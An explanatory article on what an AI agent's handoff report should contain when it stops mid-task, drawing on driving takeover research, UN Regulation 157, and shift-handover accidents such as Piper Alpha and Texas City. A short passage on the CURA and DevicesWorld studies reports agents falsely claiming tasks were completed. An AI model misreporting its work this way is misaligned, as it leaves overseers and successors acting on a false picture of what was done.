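# Handoff state reports when an AI agent stops and a human takes over

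## What a stopped agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on other systems by running code, calling outside services, sending messages or moving money. A handoff state report is the record an agent's system leaves for the person who takes over when the agent stops partway through a task. The report covers three things. *Completed side effects* are changes the agent has already made outside its own memory, such as a payment, an email or an edited file. *Outstanding obligations* are what somebody still has to do when the agent stops, such as finish part of the request, keep a promise made along the way or send a reply that is due. *Current system state* is how the affected accounts, files and schedules stand at takeover, including anything that will keep happening without further action.

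Whoever continues the work is the successor. That is usually a person, though much of the recent research puts a second agent in the role. "Handoff" means an agent passing work on, to a person or to another agent, and "handover" means one human shift passing work to the next. (The literature mixes the two words freely.)

Only a partly finished task needs a handoff report. *Do Not Restart* (2026), a paper on one model taking over another's unfinished work, treats a task as fresh until the first accepted choice or realized effect, and as over once every obligation is met. In between, the successor has fixed progress to preserve and open work to finish. In the paper's example, the task is to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and the payment has gone through but the receipt hasn't been sent. Restarting the task risks paying the invoice twice, and abandoning it leaves the receipt unsent.

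Published lists of what a handoff should contain overlap but differ. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, include the requests the agent was carrying out, the known effects, the unresolved alternatives, the remaining obligations, the actions the successor may take next and the resources already spent. They did not test this list with people, and their experiments record the decision to hand off and its cost but do not simulate the operator who receives the work. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams of people and agents, lists task summaries, current status, next action, blockers and policy constraints, and reassigns tasks only after the receiving participant accepts. It has no separate heading for effects already carried out, which seems a serious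 gap for an agent that moves money. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives a sample note for coding agents with three items: the files changed, a statement that the work is unfinished, and the latest test result, which is a failure. The note also separates what the software recorded from what the previous agent wrote.

### A conference to cancel

An agent is cancelling a conference. It must refund 120 attendees $200 each, email each person refunded, and cancel the venue by Friday 17:00, which needs finance approval. It stops on Thursday at 14:00, with the job in this condition:

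| Part of the job | Thursday, 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Refunds to 120 attendees | 73 confirmed, 1 timed out, 46 not started |
| Emails to the 73 people refunded | 60 sent |
| Finance approval for the venue cancellation | requested, not given |
| Reminder to all 120 attendees | scheduled for Friday 09:00 |
| Temporary payment credential | still valid |

Most of the technical terms refer to something in this table. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, and it runs the model's tools and records what they return. The trace is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. An effect ledger is a much narrower running record. It lists each side effect attempted, with its target, time, identifier and outcome, so it has roughly one line for each refund or email.

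Filling in the outcome requires evidence. A receipt, such as a payment provider's confirmation number, is evidence from the affected system that an action took effect. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, traces many false declarations of success to agents conflating having issued an action, seeing a plausible screen, and the result actually existing. A receipt is evidence that the result exists.

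The refund that timed out has an unknown outcome, because the agent sent the request but never learned whether it worked. Zhu and colleagues explain that such an action may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be in progress. Sending the request again is safe if it carries an idempotency key, an identifier that makes the receiving system carry out the request only once even if it arrives twice. This protection ends when the receiving system stops recognising the key, so an expired key does not make a retry safe.

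Cancelling the venue is an outstanding obligation. The missing finance approval is a blocker, an unmet condition that rules out a particular action until someone meets it. It is easy to blur the two in a summary, for example by writing "venue: pending", and then the successor can't tell whether to act or wait.

Compensation is a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. A new charge can offset a mistaken refund, though the attendee will see both on a statement. Email is harder to offset, since deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove a message already delivered. Most agent work is easier to reverse. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. The conference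 job, however, consists largely of irreversible actions.

The reminder and the credential are part of current system state, and they are why the report needs a separate section for it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, counts scheduled triggers and live credentials among the records that can shape or authorize later actions, even though nobody would naturally call them memories. A trigger can fire after the permission behind it has lapsed, and a credential can remain valid after the consent that justified it has ended. Even a complete list of what the agent did may not show that either one is still live. The survey also found little work on repair, with only 27 of the 435 works it coded offering any rollback mechanism.

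### Three ways of stopping

The table does not show why the agent stopped on Thursday, and the reason strongly affects what the successor gets to read. An agent can stop to ask for help, a person can interrupt it, or the run can end because of a crash, a forced kill or an exhausted budget.

When an agent stops to ask for help, its last step is to write to a person. The model is still running and its tools still work, so it can check facts such as an account balance before reporting them, and it can finish its message. Anthropic sampled completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, to see why the agent stops itself. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 12% because it lacked credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval before acting. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

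Stops are less orderly when a person interrupts the agent. New users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude again classified the reasons, and the figures come from one coding product, so they may differ for office work that moves money.

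What an interrupted agent can still write depends on when the stop takes effect. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system in which a cooperative pause takes effect only between completed turns. A more abrupt stop can take effect while a payment request is in transit. The agent then has no turn left to explain, and the stop itself makes the payment's outcome unknown, because software on the agent's side cannot be sure of recalling a request that a remote service has accepted unless the service provides a way to do it.

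Crashes and exhausted budgets are the worst case for a report, and they take many forms. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, assigns every run exactly one reason for ending. Besides a proper submission, the reasons include a reply cut off by the output limit before any action, a tool call the server could not parse, repetition caught by a detector, and reaching a limit on requests, output, tool calls or time. A reply that contains text but no tool call also ends the run as incomplete. The same would presumably happen to an agent that stopped to ask its user a plain question, so the benchmark's rules largely exclude the one kind of stop that gives an agent time to write a report.

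Some agents seem to run out of budget more often than others. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, examined 71 failed runs by a strong system. Six used up their steps without claiming to be finished, and one ended after a password and some test language on the screen triggered the model provider's content filter. A much smaller model hit its 100-step cap in 147 runs. The strong system's other 64 failures ended with a claim of completion, so an agent that has time to write a final report may still write a false one.

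Designers can plan for an agent reaching its budget limit because the limit is predictable. *Apodex 1.1* sets a soft deadline ahead of the hard one. At the soft deadline, the agent's loop ends normally, and the model gets one final, limited call to write up what it has. The model has no tools in that call, so it can summarize its trace but cannot check whether a timed-out refund went through. A crash comes without a comparable warning. If the model gets no last turn, the successor has only what the harness had already saved and whatever the affected systems can show, which is why the definition of the report refers to the agent's *system*.

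### Two older practices, and what "safe" means in driving

People took over half-finished work from machines and from each other long before language models, and two bodies of research on these handoffs are useful here. The first is about automated cars. UN Regulation 157, which MarkLines reproduces, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do the driving while active. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a "transition demand", more commonly known as a takeover request, and it must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond. Much of the driving research is about how long a person needs after that signal to control the car competently.

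The other practice is shift handover in hospitals, aviation and chemical plants, where poor handovers have contributed to serious accidents. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) define task handover as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task. They explain that it is hard because the information the incoming worker needs is usually split between system records and the outgoing worker's memory. The records are precise and timestamped, but they cover only what someone has set up the system to record. The outgoing worker knows the intentions and next steps, but forgets things.

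Both fields rely on the idea of situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bishop and colleagues illustrate researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness with a locked door. A worker may notice that the door is locked, understand that it blocks the current goal, and foresee needing a particular key soon. A report that gives only the fact that the door is locked leaves the successor to work out why it matters and what will be needed next.

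An agent's handoff partly resembles each practice. A driver taking over from a car's automation needs to know the current state of the road and has little use for what the car did twenty minutes ago. A nurse coming on shift needs to know what has already happened and what has been promised, which is much closer to the conference job. But a nurse's shift ends at a known hour, and the outgoing nurse is still in the building. An agent can stop as abruptly as a car's automation does, and if the agent crashes, there may be no one to question.

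Driving also has a precise definition of a safe stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Typically, the vehicle has broken down, the automation has failed, the vehicle has left the conditions the system was designed for, or the driver has ignored a takeover request. A draft UN text, shown in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* entry, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table, so newer documents may use that name.

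The term is ambiguous, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out. It can mean the safest stop the system can reach in its current state, or the stop one should expect given the vehicle and its surroundings, whatever the system's abilities. A damaged car that can do no better than stop in a live traffic lane satisfies the first meaning but not the second.

### A safe stop can still leave a mess

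A robotaxi can reduce the risk of a crash by stopping and still cause trouble for others. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In San Francisco in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in the travel lanes of one neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi that had not collided with anything stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. Tandon and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption built into the minimal risk condition, that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

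The same assumption is probably weaker for software agents. Once the conference agent stops, it starts no new refunds, which lowers one kind of risk, but deadlines still approach and remote services continue to process requests they have already accepted. Whether a stop is safe depends on what will happen if nobody acts, while resuming the work depends on what a successor can find out and then do. An operator could revoke every permission and shut an agent down with nothing still running, yet leave no usable record of which attendees had received their money.

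Work can also be resumable but unsafe to resume. Software can restart a job from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the job's progress. AWS's guidance for long-running agents, *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, warns that resuming from a checkpoint can duplicate side effects if the job's steps are not idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. A job that makes payments, for example, could pay people twice.

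Laws have so far focused on the stop itself. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not specify what counts as a safe state. Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam in *The Law of Stop*. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified what an operator must preserve or when operation may resume.

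## How long a person needs before taking over: evidence from driving

A driver taking over from an automated car goes through several stages in a few seconds. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a display. The driver looks up, puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, works out what is happening on the road, decides what to do, and steers or brakes. The driver's control of the car then takes a little longer to become stable. These stages overlap and can happen out of order, so a driver may brake before knowing what the warning was about.

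The most common measure of this process is takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count the first input as the moment the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel.

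The time budget is how long the car gives the driver. It runs from the request until the car, if it kept its speed and lane, would reach the limit of what its automation can handle, such as a crashed vehicle ahead. What is left after the takeover time is the takeover buffer:

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

If a car requests a takeover 10 seconds before reaching a blocked lane and the driver starts steering after 3 seconds, the buffer is 7 seconds. Designers have to choose the buffer beforehand, based on how long they predict the driver will need.

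### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The team analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which can show cause and effect. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover times across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. The within-experiment comparisons gave these results:

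| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
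| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A larger time budget made drivers slower to take over. Across all the studies, they averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast people can respond. For the same reason, the team argue that a short takeover time should not necessarily be a design target.

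Handheld devices slowed drivers under all three methods, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the combined model, it is about half a second (2.15 seconds without a device and 2.71 with one). Requests that pointed towards the hazard did not make drivers respond faster, though they may have helped in ways that response times don't measure.

These averages probably understate how long an unprepared driver needs. Only five of the studies used a real car, and most had each participant go through several conditions, so many of the takeovers came after some practice. The reported averages also left out people who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and takeover times have a long tail of people who need far longer than average.

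That is one reason time budgets need to be well above 2.72 seconds. The experiments that Liang, Calvert and van Lint collected suggest budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from these studies, so most of a sensible budget comes after the driver's first input.

No single time budget suits every driver and speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. A very early request can also do harm, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. The review proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly declining. The curve is qualitative, and the review sets out experiments that could test it.

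### Acting before understanding

Drivers can start steering well before they understand the scene well. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, which the review describes, drivers with a 7-second budget made their first input after an average of 2.89 seconds, but still showed low situation awareness.

This is partly because takeover time depends heavily on physical movement. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that drivers take longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request. Other studies in the review found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes with the traffic scene, which suggests a reflex. A fast response may therefore show only that the driver's hands were free.

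How a driver performs after the first input is a better guide to readiness than how quickly that input comes. In one experiment in the review, which compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard, drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. Zhang and colleagues also point to studies in which short time budgets or heavy mental workload produced fast responses with severe braking or steering. Drawing on earlier research, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* that quick responses can come with smaller safety margins and large sideways movements.

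Situation awareness is only part of being ready. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 57 drivers each did nine takeovers with a crash seven seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. They used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure each driver's situation awareness and "spare capacity", meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. In the 466 usable takeovers, higher awareness went with faster responses, especially reflexive ones, while spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover. These are statistical predictions, and drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, so their answers may partly reflect how well the takeover had gone. Still, the results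 suggest that telling people more won't help much if they are already overloaded.

The experiments timed drivers' actions and mostly assessed their awareness afterwards, so they don't give a reliable figure for how many seconds a driver needs to understand the situation. They do show that a driver's first action is a poor sign that the driver has understood it.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

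The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes some of this law for automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The wording used here is from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the four later supplements, up to June 2025, dealt with other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference.

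The cause determines when the car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car must also issue a demand immediately if a failure stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

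The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's displays must stop showing anything unrelated to driving. Within 4 seconds, the warning must escalate and, if the car is moving, include a physical signal such as vibration.

If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The car must aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on, and stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. The system then switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input.

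The regulation also lets a driver end a demand by taking hold of the wheel, but only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this when the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making head movements directed towards driving. A driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system may therefore check where a driver is looking, but it doesn't test whether the driver has understood the situation.

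Newer rules may put more weight on the driver's readiness. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, including a new UN Regulation 185. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an addition. It would require the system to cancel the switch to manual driving and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the transition time runs out.

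Regulation 157 also requires a data recorder that stores an entry whenever the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and, where relevant, a reason. For a transition demand, the reason might be a planned event, a system failure or a driver who has left the seat. The recorder must be protected against tampering, and its data must survive a crash of a specified severity and remain retrievable without the car's main power supply. The driver cannot switch the automation on unless the recorder is working.

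### What a request should say

The only instruction the regulation requires is a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The car may add text or warning symbols, but it need not explain what lies ahead. Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers would benefit from hearing more.

Forty drivers took part in pairs, in a simulator with two steering wheels. One drove while playing the part of the automation, then handed control to the other by speaking. Each pair completed 36 handovers, six in each of six conditions. In the first and last conditions they could say whatever they liked. In between, in varying order, they tried four set methods:

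- The outgoing driver read out a checklist covering hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and the action required, and the incoming driver repeated each item back.
- The outgoing driver turned the same checklist into questions, such as what was in the left lane, and the incoming driver had to look and answer.
- The incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know.
- The outgoing driver gave a 60-second countdown and no information about the road.

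When drivers were first free to choose how to hand over, 85% of handovers consisted only of announcing the change of control and confirming it. After drivers had tried the four methods, this fell to 30%, and the average number of kinds of information per handover rose from 0.39 to 1.6. Some of that increase may be due to practice or to copying the methods they had just used, since the second free condition always came last.

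Drivers found open questions and the countdown less demanding and more usable than either checklist. But eight comments called the countdown unsafe, and seven called it stressful. Nine comments praised the safety of the read-back checklist, and nine called it frustrating. Ten comments praised open questions for letting drivers find out what they personally needed. Clark notes, however, that drivers using open questions may never hear something important because they did not think to ask.

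The methods had little effect on how drivers' speed changed after they took control. But sideways movement over the first five seconds was greater after the quiz-style checklist than after the read-back checklist or open questions. Clark suggests this may be because drivers had to search the scene for answers. If so, checking a driver's understanding *during* a takeover can interfere with the driving.

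The experiment did not measure whether any of the methods improved situation awareness, and Clark lists that as a question for further research. It also used people in place of automation. Clark later designed an automated assistant on the principle that driver and car should exchange messages like co-drivers.

### What carries over to software agents

Drivers can manage with so little information partly because they can see the traffic and lane markings by looking up, and their speed by glancing at the dashboard. A person taking over the half-cancelled conference cannot see its state this way, because the refunds are recorded with the payment provider, the emails are in the mail system, and the reminder is in a scheduler the person may not know exists. Evidence that drivers cope with a bare request or a countdown therefore does not carry over to an agent's successor, who needs the report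 to supply much of the information a driver gets by looking.

The times in seconds don't carry over either. When the conference agent stops, the reminder is 19 hours away and the deadline for cancelling the venue is 27 hours away. Reaching for a steering wheel is no longer a meaningful part of the delay, but finding a person may be. Regulation 157 can assume that someone is in the driver's seat, because the car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves it for more than a second. An agent's successor may be asleep or in a meeting, or nobody may have appointed one. (Some agents will leave much less time than this one, for instance if they stop halfway through repairing a live website.)

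The idea of a time budget is still useful, although one job can have several. The conference job has one for stopping the reminder, another for cancelling the venue, and perhaps a third for retrying the timed-out refund before its idempotency key expires. A report that gives a single deadline, or just the word "urgent", would hide these differences.

The rule for planned events also applies well to AI agents. A car must ask for help early enough to complete its fallback if nobody answers. If the fallback for the conference job is to pause the reminder, the system must ask early enough to still be able to pause it before 09:00 on Friday. Stopping the agent is not enough, because the reminder would still go out.

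The gap between acting and understanding very likely exists in office work too, where it may be more dangerous. A driver who misjudges a lane change sees the car drift and can correct it, but a successor who presses "resume" and refunds someone twice may not notice until the accounts fail to balance. A quick click is therefore weak evidence that the successor is ready to take control.

Other effects found in driving probably also occur in agent handoffs, but at different sizes. Practice should help, and people can easily miss a message that appears only on a dashboard, as drivers can miss a visual-only takeover request. The harm from asking too early may have a different cause. A driver might dismiss an early request as a false alarm, whereas an early report on a workflow can go out of date before anyone reads it.

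Software could adopt, almost unchanged, the rule that the automation may not start unless its data recorder works. For example, an agent's harness could refuse to send a payment when it cannot write to the effect ledger. What the car's recorder stores would be much less useful to a successor, because it is meant to establish how the system and the driver interacted. A similar log for the conference agent would show when the agent started, when it stopped and why, but not who had been refunded.

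## What outgoing staff must pass on: evidence from shift handover

Operators of an oil platform or a refinery can't see inside the pipes, so they depend on instruments and on what the previous shift tells them. Their situation is closer than a driver's to that of the person who takes over from the conference agent. Two well-documented accidents began partly because the previous shift left something out.

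### Piper Alpha: a missing valve

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people, including two rescuers. Little physical evidence survived, so the public inquiry under Lord Cullen relied heavily on witnesses. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the inquiry concluded that the first explosion most likely came from a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate (mainly propane) where maintenance staff had removed a safety valve.

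The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes the inquiry's report, explains how operators came to start a pump with its relief valve missing. The platform used written permits to control maintenance, and this pump had two, one for repairs to the pump and one for testing the relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. They could not finish by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the valve permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the job's status.

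At the handover, staff discussed the pump repair but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different rooms. When the pump in use failed later in the shift, the operators knew only about the repair permit for the spare and had it put back into service. The blank plate was hard to see from the pump.

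The handover left out that the valve had been removed, which belongs under current system state. It should also have listed refitting the valve as an outstanding obligation, and the valve's absence as a blocker to starting the pump. Any one of these three entries might have prevented the restart.

The way staff organised the permits also mattered, because each permit covered one job but the operators needed to know everything about one pump. An agent's records could have the same gap. Someone about to cancel the conference venue needs to see every entry about the venue, whichever task or agent produced it.

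### Texas City: an ambiguous log entry

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and had to fill a 170-foot tower with raffinate, a flammable liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the night shift began the start-up and then stopped, leaving the day shift to resume it. This interruption was unusual, and the written procedure covered only a continuous start-up.

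The night operator who filled the tower did not follow the procedure document or mark off completed steps, and left about an hour early after briefly describing the work to a supervisor and a colleague. The colleague, who had not done the filling, then handed over to the day operator. The log contained one line about the job: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, "raff" meant raffinate, and "pack" was refinery slang for fill. (A footnote in the same investigation report gives the entry as "ISOM: Packed raff with raff", which is no clearer.) The day operator took it to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and pipework.

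The log didn't list the start-up steps already carried out, which belong under completed side effects. Without that list, the day operator had to judge the state of the unit from its instruments, which were wrong. Operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any. Shortly before the explosion, the level gauge, which covered only the bottom of the tower, showed about 8 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed during the night, but nobody had noticed, so the failure wasn't in the log either.

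Nobody told the operators about a blocker, either. According to the refinery's shift director, that morning's management meeting ended with the understanding that this section would not start, because its storage tanks seemed to be full.

Spoken instructions were also misunderstood. A lead operator explained by phone and radio where the products should go, but nobody wrote the instruction down. The lead operator believed the message was to keep *light* raffinate out of its usual tank. The day operator understood that *heavy* raffinate should not go to storage, and closed the valve that would have drained the tower.

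A better log would have given the day operator a reason to question the gauge. It still might not have prevented the explosion, since the Board also blamed faulty equipment, exhausted and overstretched staff, poor training and years of cost-cutting.

### What the British regulator recommends

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take responsibility. The exchange should be face to face, two-way, and both spoken and written. The two sides should be jointly responsible for it and take as much time as it needs. Organisations should decide what it covers by analysing what the incoming staff need to know.

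HSE suggests using at least two methods for any important message, such as a written note to back up a conversation. Texas City shows why, because the day operator couldn't question the author of the log entry or reread the spoken instruction about the valve.

HSE also asks organisations to identify which handovers carry more risk. Its guidance singles out those that:

- follow a long absence from work
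- pass work from experienced to inexperienced staff, or the other way round
- happen while the plant is behaving abnormally
- come partway through a maintenance job
- take place while a safety system is overridden or out of use.

Agent handoffs are likely to meet several of these conditions at once. The work is unfinished, the agent may have stopped because something went wrong, and the person taking over may not have looked at the job for hours. If HSE's criteria carry over, most agent handoffs deserve the same care as a refinery's riskiest shift handovers.

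HSE's advice to finish maintenance within one shift where possible could also apply to AI agents. An agent that has just made a refund and is nearing its budget limit could send the email for that refund and then stop, rather than begin another refund.

### What other industries do

Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019) identified 19 handover techniques in high-risk industries. The version of their review in Clark's thesis covers 83 sources, including 40 on healthcare, 20 on aviation and 17 on energy. The most common technique was a standard protocol, usually a checklist or mnemonic, which about two-thirds of the sources discussed as a workable method (54, or 52 according to the review's text). Spoken communication appeared in 38 sources, the use of past information in 35, two-way exchange in 29, face-to-face meetings in 22 and read-back in 10. These counts measure how often researchers discuss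 a technique, which may not reflect how well it works.

Handover protocols vary with how much the incoming person can see. British air traffic controllers use PRAWNS, which stands for pressure, runway, area, weather, non-standard priority information and strip data (the status of each aircraft). It describes present conditions and leaves the controller to interpret them. Controllers can manage with this partly because they also watch the radar before and after taking over. Hospitals often use SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), which includes the history and the reasoning because staff cannot judge a patient's condition at a glance. A person taking over from an AI agent cannot judge its unfinished work at a glance either, so SBAR is probably the better model.

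The case for two-way exchange is that the outgoing person does not know which parts the listener has misunderstood, and the listener may know exactly what is unclear. Questions let the listener clear up those points, and read-back lets the speaker catch mistakes. The review reports that some space mission controllers refuse to take control without a spoken update. But a two-way channel is not enough by itself. The Texas City operators were talking by phone and radio, and either could have asked which raffinate the other meant.

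### I-PASS

I-PASS is a protocol for handovers between doctors in training. The table sets out its five items, with equivalents from the conference job.

| Item | In a hospital | In the conference job |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How sick the patient is | Most urgent: a reminder goes to all 120 attendees at 09:00 on Friday |
| **P**atient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since and the current plan | 73 refunds confirmed, 1 unknown, 46 not started; 60 emails sent |
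| **A**ction list | What the receiver has to do | Check the unknown refund, make the remaining ones, send the missing emails, chase finance |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | Whom to call if finance has not answered by Friday noon |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points and the sender corrects them | The successor restates the position and the first step, and checks them against the record |

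Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the protocol in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. When scoring handovers, they counted an action list as present if it said there was "nothing to do", and a contingency plan as present if it said no problems were expected. Agents' reports should also state when there is nothing to do or no problems are expected, because a blank could mean that nobody checked.

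The study covered children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then collected data for another six at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves. Nurses searched medical records, incident reports and daily surveys of the doctors for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each possible error without knowing which period it came from.

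| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spoken handover, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% across 10,740 admissions. Unpreventable harm did not change by a statistically significant amount. Neither did handover time, so the improvement did not seem to take the doctors extra time.

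Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of these, the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall would be about 17%. At one of the other three, the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though this could have been chance. Handovers improved at all nine, so better handovers did not reliably lead to fewer errors. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed.

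The study's main weakness is that it compared each hospital with itself at an earlier time. Anything else that changed over the year, such as new staff or another safety campaign, could also have reduced errors. Matching the seasons and staggering the start dates make some alternative explanations less likely, as does the steady rate of unpreventable harm. But Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't prove that I-PASS caused the improvement, and The Hospitalist (2015) makes the same point. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in.

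The study also cannot show which part of the programme helped, because the hospitals introduced the mnemonic together with a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. An agent's developer who copies the mnemonic's five headings would copy only one part of that programme.

AHRQ, a US government health research agency, says the study establishes I-PASS as the "gold standard" for clinical handovers. That claim seems too strong for one before-and-after study, even though an earlier single-hospital study by the same group also found fewer errors. Desmedt (2021), a systematic review of clinical handover, found little evidence about what best practice is.

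### Do checklists crowd out judgement?

People can complete a checklist without doing what it asks. Before the Texas City start-up, a supervisor told technicians there was no time to finish testing the alarms, then initialled the procedure to show that the tests were finished. A trainee, at a supervisor's direction, initialled the steps confirming that staffing was adequate and that unsafe conditions had been corrected, though neither was true.

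Checklists can also replace thinking and conversation. Clark cites researchers who warn that rigid checklists push handovers towards one-way transfer of information, with the outgoing person reading down the list while the other listens. A list designed for one setting may leave out what matters in another, or fill the handover with irrelevant detail. Some nursing researchers would rather improve how staff talk to each other than impose a strict format.

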